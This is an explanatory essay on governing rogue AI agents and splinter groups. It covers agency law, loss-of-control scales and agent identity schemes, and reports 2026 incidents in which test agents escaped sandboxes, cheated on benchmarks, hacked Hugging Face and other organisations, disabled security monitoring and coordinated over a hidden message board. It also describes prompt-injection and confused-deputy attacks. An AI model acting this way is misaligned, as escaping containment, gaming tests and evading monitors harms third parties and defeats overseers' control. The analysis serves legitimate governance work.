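# Governing rogue AI agents and splinter groups

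## What it means to break from a principal's control

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. Companies give agents log-ins, budgets and access to other organisations' systems, which an agent can then use in ways nobody approved. A group of people inside a company, an army or a government may also break away and keep using the organisation's AI. Governing rogue agents and splinter groups means detecting them, tracing them, cutting them off and deciding who is responsible for the damage. All of this depends on knowing what they had permission to do, and the law had terms for this long before AI.

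### Authority and its limits

A company might give an employee a payment card to book her travel to a trade fair. The company is the principal, meaning the person, company or state on whose behalf an agent acts and who sets the limits of the agent's authority. The employee is the agent, and giving her the card for this purpose is delegation. Her sanctioned authority is what the company has permitted, such as an economy flight and a hotel near the fair, provided the manager who approved it was entitled to do so. The card would also pay for a week in Lisbon, which the company has not permitted. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's point that the purposes for which an agent may use a power are narrower than those for which the agent could use it.

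Principals never write out all of an agent's authority, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how lawyers determine the rest. Express authority is what the principal actually conferred, such as the permissions a company's travel policy gives an employee travelling for work. Implied authority is what courts infer from the employee's position, from custom, or from what is reasonably incidental to the express permission, such as taking a taxi from the airport. Ostensible authority is what the employee appears to have because of how the company presents her to outsiders, and it can oblige the company to pay a hotel for a booking it had privately forbidden.

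The company could instead give the card number to an AI agent and tell it to book the same trip. The software is not legally an agent, because the American restatement of agency law that Kolt uses admits only individuals, organisations and other bodies with legal capacity. The relationship has the same structure, but much of what kept the employee in line, such as knowing what a business trip is and wanting to keep her job, does not carry over. The company therefore has to record more of what it means. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls such a record a mandate. It consists of the goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints that the principal sets by its own act and can revoke. The principal revokes a mandate by withdrawing a credential or permission so that other systems stop honouring it, as a bank does when it cancels the card.

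Software can enforce only part of a mandate. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegations that expire on a set date, hold only under a condition such as a region, limit how many times the agent can pass them on, or require approval from several principals. These all govern access to resources, because constraining everything an agent might do is much harder. A bank can enforce a spending cap, for example, but it can't easily enforce an instruction to book "a sensible hotel".

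Identifying the principal also takes some care. The developer builds the model and the deployer puts it to work, often for a user who is neither. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of an agent that, while working for a user, collects training data for the company that supplied its model. That agent has exceeded its authority and wronged the user, even if it was useful to the company.

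### Five ways to get the same bad result

If an AI agent harms a third party by making a payment or breaking into a system, any of five different things may have happened.

An agent that causes harm may have done what its principal ordered. Suppose a fraudster tells his agent to send out ten thousand fake invoices, and it sends them. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, correct instruction-following cannot prevent harm when the instruction itself is harmful. The fraudster could have stopped the agent but didn't want to, so stopping it falls to the developer, which can watch for abuse and train the model to refuse, and to the banks and email providers involved.

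An AI agent that does something its principal didn't want may have malfunctioned. Suppose an AI travel agent books the right hotel for the wrong month. It had permission to book hotels but did the job badly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classifies such cases as "mistakes", meaning harm that the system did not know it would cause, and recommends remedies that work for human error, such as testing. The deployer could have prevented this mistake by adding a confirmation step before payment.

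An outsider may have hijacked the agent. For example, a hotel's web page carries hidden text telling visiting agents to buy gift vouchers, and an AI travel agent buys some. The deployer could have prevented this by not letting text from a web page trigger a payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version between machines, called the "confused deputy", in which an agent without a permission makes a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. Language models are especially prone to this because developers do not generally train them to question the authority behind a prompt.

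A rogue agent acts outside its authority without any human directing it to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI ran the test, so it was the party that could have stopped the models before they reached anyone else.

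A principal can also lose control of an agent when the agent obeys the wrong people. For example, four engineers might fall out with their company's board, keep their log-ins, and tell the company's agent to copy the customer database and rent servers for a rival business. They are a splinter group, meaning people who break from the company, force or state they belong to and keep using its resources. The agent works as designed throughout, and making it better at following human wishes may make things worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some techniques for doing this also raise the risk of misuse, including by people inside the leading laboratories. The company could guard against this by cancelling the engineers' log-ins or requiring a second approval from somebody outside the group.

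The hardest distinction to draw is between a malfunction and a rogue agent. DeepMind calls a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and mistaken if it does so unknowingly. The evaluation organisation METR takes a similar approach in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Knowledge is a natural test for a human employee, but it is hard to apply to software because, as Kolt notes, working out what an AI agent "knows" remains an open scientific question. It is easier to check whether an agent exceeded its authority, because an investigator can compare its mandate with the log.

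Defining "rogue" this way ignores motive, so it puts a clumsy agent under the same heading as a cunning one. Sometimes there is evidence to tell them apart. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that when one agent planned to take a useful dataset, others asked whether this was "within scope", and one suggested that they needed permission. Such messages help in judging how much to worry about a model and how to retrain it, but the agents would have been outside their authority even without them. An agent can also go rogue without seeking power. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived in order to finish them, or to seem to, but METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

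### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control here means that those responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct or stop it. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compare two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent that wiped a company's live database after explicit instructions to change nothing meets the European definition, read literally, but not the report's, because the humans easily regained control.

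In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), published that November, the remedy is to grade events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both keeping the AI from doing more damage and halting the process it has already set off. There are three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
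- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main example.

To find the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, identified 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate losses in dollars. They classed eight as Bounded and four as Strict. The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion in losses. Apollo got this figure by adjusting for inflation a threshold from a 2011 American government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it cost $1 billion. The upper line is existential catastrophe, for which the literature offers no agreed number. An event's score on the logarithmic scale is 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars)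 ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion), which puts the $1.4 billion line at 62 out of 100.

Apollo Research calls the taxonomy approximate, but the chart makes it look more precise than it is. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so both axes show the same measure. The cheapest scenario they plotted cost $30 billion, about twenty times the lower threshold, so the scenarios do not establish where that threshold belongs. The 2011 assessment also set a threshold of $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, but Apollo chose the higher figure. An agent that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would therefore count as a national-level event for the American government but only as a Deviation for Apollo.

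With that caution, the five cases can be placed on the scale. The hotel booking with the wrong date is a Deviation. Apollo itself puts two real episodes in that category: the wiped database, and a purchase OpenAI's Operator agent made when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. Both of those agents were rogue, in a small way, by the test of authority. The July intrusion is probably a Deviation too, since a breach of that kind falls far short of $1.4 billion. Malfunctions and rogue agents could both escalate to Bounded, and Apollo treats either as a possible trigger for the worst outcomes.

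The other cases don't fit the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control well. An agent that carries out orders from a fraudster or a splinter group is fully under someone's control, even though the damage could run to many billions. A hijacked agent is in much the same position for as long as the hijacker can steer it. The military use of the term is broader. Stix and colleagues note that in defence it can mean an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, a sense that clearly covers both the hijacker and the splinter group. The military sense is more useful for governing splinter groups because the rightful principal is the one who has lost control.

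Damage is also a late sign that an agent has broken from control. METR grades incidents by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Its scale runs from agents that stayed within the bounds of the task to agents that would resist an active investigation or a shutdown. An agent that did no damage but hid well would score near zero on Apollo's scale and high on METR's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applies this approach to rogue deployments, which it defines as sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The term is narrower than "rogue agent", which can include an agent that exceeds its authority in full view of its supervisors. METR judged that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at that time, but could not have made them highly robust.

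### Vague orders and conflicting orders

The test of authority works only if someone can say what the agent was authorized to do. On 3 October 2026 an OpenAI agent repairing software switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), it treated an earlier instruction, not to send messages while searching the workplace chat, as a reason to suppress the alerts. That is a strained reading of the instruction, but the wording allows it.

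Agency law already addresses cases like this employee's. Kolt explains that an agent must infer "in a reasonable manner" what the principal wants, and must sometimes go back and ask. Vague instructions do leave room for discretion, often on purpose. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, leaving the agent to choose the platform and the goods. But the law defines agency as acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Only a very clear instruction could show that a principal wanted to give up the means of exercising that control, and a remark about chat messages is not nearly clear enough. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the cause was overzealous instruction-following or a tendency to evade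 monitoring, but the agent acted outside its authority in either case.

Asking for clarification takes the principal's time, and if she must answer forty questions about a trip, she might as well book it herself. Asking also doesn't help when the agent has lost track of the limit. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained them to do better. The principal also wrote the vague instruction, and calling the agent rogue should not excuse the company for that.

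Conflicting orders are harder, though some apparent conflicts are not real conflicts. In OpenAI's account, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, one of its models had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model got past restrictions on outside access and submitted them there. Only the Slack instruction came from the principal. The GitHub instruction was part of the task materials, and an agent does not gain authority merely by reading a document.

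Suppose instead that the finance director tells the travel agent to stop all spending, while the head of sales tells it to book tonight's flights, and each is entitled to give it orders. Agency law recognises such coprincipals. For AI assistants, the review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) finds working methods for tying each instruction to a person and that person's authority. It leaves conflicts among several principals to future work, with proposals that draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. Unless the company has ranked the two managers, the agent is not rogue whichever order it follows. The company has left a gap in the agent's mandate and has to fill it. Pausing to ask both managers is a decent stopgap, but both a pause and a rule that both must approve favour the finance director, who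 wanted spending to stop.

Whether an agent has broken from its principal's control is harder to judge when people dispute who the principal is. If a company's board splits and each half sends orders with valid credentials, the agent cannot determine which half represents the company. One half may be a splinter group, and a court may have to decide which.

### Three borrowed models

Little settled law was written for actors of this kind, so people use older models. One treats a rogue agent as compromised software, with a fault or infection that engineers find, isolate and repair. Another treats rogue agents as insurgents, an organised group that has rejected an authority's control, holds its own resources and may have to be fought, negotiated with or held to rules. A third treats a rogue agent as a rogue state, which outsiders cannot command, so they resort to pressure, deterrence and bargaining.

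## The 2026 incidents and how long they went unnoticed

In early July 2026, OpenAI repaired an internal service that its agents had been misusing, then restarted its tests. Within days, the agents broke into Hugging Face. The searches that followed found earlier break-ins by other agents, some of which had happened months before. The victims generally learned of these break-ins from the developer.

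### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the scores would show the models' full ability. The benchmark had 898 tasks, and OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, traces most of the cheating to agents whose tasks were unintentionally impossible.

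OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In METR's interpretation, they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. They gained nothing from the attack, because most already had the right answers through cheating and OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the further check they were trying to get around.

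The main dates come from OpenAI's August account and from the technical report that OpenAI released with it:

- **12 May:** During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. This is the first unapproved message.
- **About 26 May:** Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team sees some of this, and some of the message-board activity.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents scanning the research network. On-call staff trace the scanning to the hacking tests and advise that the tests need not stop.
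- **5 July:** After the agents' activity crashes an internal service, OpenAI opens a security incident. It rebuilds the service and resumes testing on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet.
- **10 July:** Agents find log-in credentials for Hugging Face accounts and start using them. The intrusion continues until 13 July.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses that an unidentified AI agent system has broken in.
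- **19 July:** An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems sets off a full investigation.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI admits its involvement publicly.

The alert of 19 July came 68 days after the first unapproved message. For roughly the last 54 of those days, somebody at OpenAI had seen part of what was going on, which makes the delay look worse.

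Hugging Face was much quicker to notice its incident, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted system that looks for unusual patterns in security data. The company then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack material, so it switched to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Hugging Face still did not know whose agents were responsible, and it reported the incident to the police without a suspect.

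Five days passed between that disclosure and OpenAI's admission. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered the connection three days later, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

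Luck also helped OpenAI discover what had happened. The 19 July alert was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might not have found out until Hugging Face traced that server address.

### Why the early signs went nowhere

Different people at OpenAI knew about different parts of the incidents. One team saw the message board in late May, and a different team handled the July outage. The staff who responded to the alert of 27 June identified the board and recognised that agents were using it to move around the network. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know the board existed or how much the agents were communicating.

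The June alert was probably easy to dismiss. Scanning a network looks like an attack, but these agents were taking a hacking test, which could innocently explain it. The people on call also had to decide whether to stop an expensive experiment, and OpenAI has since conceded that the rules were unclear about when to escalate and who could halt a run.

By 5 July the evidence was harder to dismiss because the agents had created an unauthorised user account with lasting access. OpenAI responded as it would to compromised software, taking the service offline, cancelling credentials, blocking the known weaknesses and telling the vendor. These repairs were sensible, but the agents that had found the weaknesses were still in use, and some had been trained while the first message board was running. The repairs held the agents back for about a day after testing resumed.

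Chain-of-thought monitoring, which uses software to read a model's written reasoning, might have caught all this earlier. OpenAI already used it on many of its models, but not in these tests. The company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors specifically on the kinds of behaviour the incident involved. A warning also doesn't help much if the people who receive it let the tests continue, as they did on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

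This explanation of the missed signs is OpenAI's own. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and read more than a thousand agent transcripts, but their review did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The independent review therefore covered almost none of the warnings from May and June.

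### The other break-ins

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. By 24 July, the review had uncovered three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations, the earliest in April. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

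In one case, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic security checks removed it. In the third, a model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

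Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of the three at first, and neither had noticed anything. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a break-in that its search had missed, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. They widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Anthropic reported in September that it had found nothing else as serious.

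Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company during testing. It said it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective (Fortune, 2026). The security firm Irregular had supplied both this test and Anthropic's. Irregular's spokesperson said the problem with the test environment was the "exact same" one that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026).

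Google's case also arose in a test by Irregular. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini models got onto the open web in May and entered three companies' servers, reportedly without retrieving any information. Google confirmed this in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. In *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), TechSpot accuses Google of keeping the matter quiet for months. The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google are therefore not fully independent, since all three involved one contractor's test environments.

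The Australian case had no such contractor. On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

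OpenAI discovered the break-in only in mid-August, while going through old training and test records because of Hugging Face. It then waited until 10 September to tell anyone in Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from press reports and OpenAI's statements. OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, where staff checked the inbox once a day. They read the email on 11 September, told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

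OpenAI took about two months to discover the break-in and then waited nearly four weeks to disclose it, which accounts for the 84 days between the break-in and the email. Better monitoring would shorten only the time before discovery. The delay afterwards was OpenAI's choice, and a duty to report could forbid it.

| Case | Break-in (2026) | First to notice | Victim told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
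| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Already knew; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April onwards | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July, except one it could not reach | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Anthropic, August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | OpenAI, mid-August | 10 September | 24 September, by the government |
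| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear | September, by the press |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have caught the intruders itself. Its disclosure and OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic's review, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its own records after the same incident. If Hugging Face had not detected the intrusion and made it public, the older break-ins might still be unnoticed in the logs. Most organisations an agent might enter are less well equipped to detect it than Hugging Face, which is an AI company.

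### What incident databases count

Several organisations try to keep a public tally of incidents. In October, Mawson (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022. Mawson also reported that OpenAI alone had disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. A database could count those cases as one incident or 53, and counting them separately would more than double the Vienna total.

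The break-ins are also hard to count. Anthropic's first three incidents covered six test runs, four of them against the same company. The Hugging Face intrusion usually counts as one event, even though it involved about 700 agents.

Databases built on public reports also repeat those reports' errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries, and it has at least two entries for the Meta case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered the other company's systems, and classes this as harm to property. Anyone counting these entries would record one event as two incidents, one of them harmful.

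The larger gap is in incidents that never become public. METR had already documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for companies to log such events systematically and investigate the worst. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, may not close this gap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require reports only of events outside "structured testing". Most of the break-ins described here happened during such testing.

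Public counts are therefore a minimum, and a poor guide to trends. Many of the 2026 cases came to light because companies started looking in July. A rise in the numbers after that date could reflect more searching, more misbehaviour or both.

### Misaligned agents or badly built tests

People who accept all these facts still disagree about what went wrong. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says of the OpenAI agent, "It's not gone rogue", because it was cheating to complete a task it had been given. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, calls it "definitely rogue" because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. Hobbhahn is right if the test is whether the agent exceeded its authority, while Woodward's point is about its motive. But calling the agent rogue does not settle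 whether the fault lay mainly in the model or in the test around it, which would need different fixes.

Many security specialists blame the test. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the escape "a classic containment failure", stresses that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards, and recommends treating OpenAI's story as marketing until someone corroborates it. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the July statement a PR announcement first and an admission second. METR's later reading of the transcripts supports the central claim that the agents organised the attack themselves, though the suspicion was reasonable at the time.

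The argument for blaming the test environments is strongest where Irregular supplied them. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that configuration errors gave the models at Anthropic and Meta access to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find and exploit an unknown flaw. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such "misconfigurations" unacceptable and asked for federal standards on testing and containment.

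A measurement by OpenAI also supports this side. Running the benchmark with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

Those who blame the models point to what the agents wrote as they worked. Some noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but went ahead, while others saw the same message board and refused to take part. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication and complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI still treats its problem as mostly prosaic. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

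In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. Its researchers then re-ran the PyPI case from various points, changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did little to change what Claude Mythos 5 did, although the model more readily admitted that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic concluded instead that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. One of Anthropic's new monitors also accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated, and would have missed the incident.

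Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so this case is hard to blame on configuration.

In the two companies' experiments, both the model and its surroundings made a large difference, so neither camp's explanation is enough alone. OpenAI kept the models the same and changed their surroundings, and behaviour improved greatly. Anthropic kept the surroundings the same and changed the model, using a simulated test with no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment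 was simulated, so their rate in a real environment could be lower.

Test environments are easier to fix than a model's behavior. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and an outside inspector could check that they are isolated without having to determine what the model believes. But a company can't isolate an agent whose job is to book flights or repair a customer's website, so after deployment, more depends on how the model behaves and how quickly someone notices a problem.

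## Tracing an agent to the person or body behind it

Hugging Face caught its intruders but learned whose agents they were only when OpenAI told it. A victim's logs usually show the network addresses that requests came from, the accounts they used and the commands they ran. An address points to a machine, which the attacker may have rented or broken into. An account may belong to someone whose password the agent found. The commands may look like the work of a particular model, but thousands of customers may use that model, and if it is open-weight, people can run it without being anyone's customer.

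Tracing means finding out which system carried out an act and whose system it was. Whether the law attributes the act to a company or a state is a separate question.

### What counts as one agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imaginary householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-weight agents to examine nearby access points. Those agents consult an AI-run mapping service. Three months later the FBI visits because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-weight agents no longer exist. An agent using the name and build number of the assistant's model approved the connection, but nobody claims that agent.

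An investigator here has records but doesn't know what to count as one agent. The seventeen copies could be one agent, because they started out identical, or seventeen, because each has its own task and memory. Counting by model fails when models from several companies work together, and counting by running copy gives units that may last only seconds. An agent that runs for years may receive new weights, instructions and memories until nothing of the original remains. If someone copies it during that time, two agents have an equal claim to be the original. Inspecting the models doesn't settle the question either, because nobody can yet reliably read an agent's goals from its weights.

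An investigator does not always need to decide how many agents there were. If all seventeen copies worked for the householder, the investigator can connect what any of them did to the householder. Arbel and colleagues call this link thin identity.

### An identity scheme, step by step

Suppose a company's AI travel agent wants to book a hotel room, and the hotel wants to know whose agent it is. A scheme for answering that has six steps:

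1. A registry issues the agent an identifier, along with a secret key for signing messages. The deployer has to apply for one. If it doesn't, there is nothing to trace, and nobody supplies a person running an open-weight model at home who could insist on it. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends registration before an agent first acts, because an agent registered later has no record of who authorised its earlier acts.
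2. The registry binds the identifier to a responsible principal. It has to check that the company exists and that the applicant may speak for it, and the company has to report changes. Otherwise the trail ends at a shell company or a former owner. Arbel and colleagues would borrow a rule from land registration, under which a change of owner takes effect only once it is on the public record.
3. The agent presents the identifier with its booking request and signs the request with the key. The software around the agent has to do this every time. It also has to give each sub-agent a credential with narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. A sub-agent that starts up outside this software carries no credential, so the hotel can't connect it to the company.
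4. The hotel checks the signature against the registry's records, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. The check might take 100 to 300 milliseconds. The hotel has to build it and turn away agents that fail, because a displayed name proves nothing. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, had twenty researchers probe agents with email and chat accounts for two weeks. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some were vulnerable to people posing as their owners.
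5. Both sides log the exchange. An investigator can then follow a purchase from the copy that made it, through the agent that delegated the power, to the principal. If only the deployer keeps a log, the victim depends on the deployer's honesty and willingness to search. Having each side sign its own record helps, although two parties who collude could still sign matching false ones.
6. The registry or the principal revokes the identifier if something goes wrong. Every party that might accept it has to find out quickly, and a hotel relying on yesterday's list will go on taking bookings. Revocation also doesn't by itself stop the agent from running.

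Several of these steps depend on people who may not want to cooperate. An agent exposes its user to liability, so even honest users have some reason to keep its actions hard to trace. Businesses may prefer not to ask who is behind an agent, because checking costs money and ignorance can be a defence. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents taking economically significant actions to present credentials, and businesses to check them, as banks must check who their customers are. A business that skipped the check might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

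Governments have only begun working on ways to trace agents to the people or bodies behind them. Shapira and colleagues note that the American standards agency NIST made agent identity a priority in February 2026. Singapore is exploring whether to adapt the web's domain name system to track agents. The European Union requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems in a database, but *Law at the Speed of AI* estimates that most agents fall outside that rule.

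### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues argue that finding the human behind an agent won't be enough. The principal may be dead, bankrupt or abroad, and even a careful principal cannot watch every decision an agent makes. The law punishes a shop worker who commits a murder, whether or not it also holds the employer liable. They want the law to be able to penalize AI agents too, by taking away money or permissions that the agents need. This requires what they call thick identity, which means dividing AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved.

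An example with identical twins, Anna and Betty, shows where to draw the boundary between one agent and two. Suppose Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna. Punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. Now suppose each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. One can take the punishment while the other keeps the proceeds, so the law has to treat them as one. Copies of a model could resemble either pair. Copies that only want the user to have a flight can work as a team, but copies that each want to be the one to book it are rivals.

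An outsider can't easily tell which kind of copies it is dealing with, so the proposal is to make the AIs sort themselves into units. The legal form is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which is owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs. It can hold property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits. An act legally counts as the A-corp's own if and only if it carries the A-corp's digital certificate, so the law doesn't require anyone to identify which copy performed it. An AI manager holds the master key and can issue limited, revocable permissions to other AIs.

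The sorting is supposed to come from scarcity. AIs need money and computing power to achieve anything, and in this system the A-corp holds both. A manager that gives broad powers to an AI with different goals risks losing those resources to theft or a court judgment, so it has a reason to share the master key only with AIs whose goals it trusts. A-corps that choose badly run out of money and fail. On this argument, each surviving A-corp will behave like a single agent that responds to legal penalties, and outsiders don't need to know how many AIs are involved.

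One objection is that this treats software as if it had human desires and fears. Arbel and colleagues reply that they need only assume that agents adjust to disincentives, and have built a simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. But reacting to a penalty stated in a simulation is easier than avoiding a lawsuit that might come a year later.

Another objection is that a badly motivated AI could behave well until it became powerful, and that owning property would help it get there. The reply is that courts can seize property held openly, and that other A-corps would have an interest in defending a legal order they profit from. This works only while courts can still enforce their orders against the AI, and the concern is that they could not do so once it became powerful. A related worry is that A-corps might come to own much of the economy. The answer given is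 that humans could tax them, limit their size and keep them out of critical sectors.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning algorithm-run businesses, which he expects to be useful mostly for crime. He also worries that they would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments can control access to American markets and to computing power.

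The threat of losing assets might discipline an AI that runs a business for years, but it would probably have done little to deter the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. They owned nothing a court could take, and they were pursuing a benchmark score over a few days. Selection is also slow, and badly run A-corps fail after they have harmed someone.

### A registry of current authority

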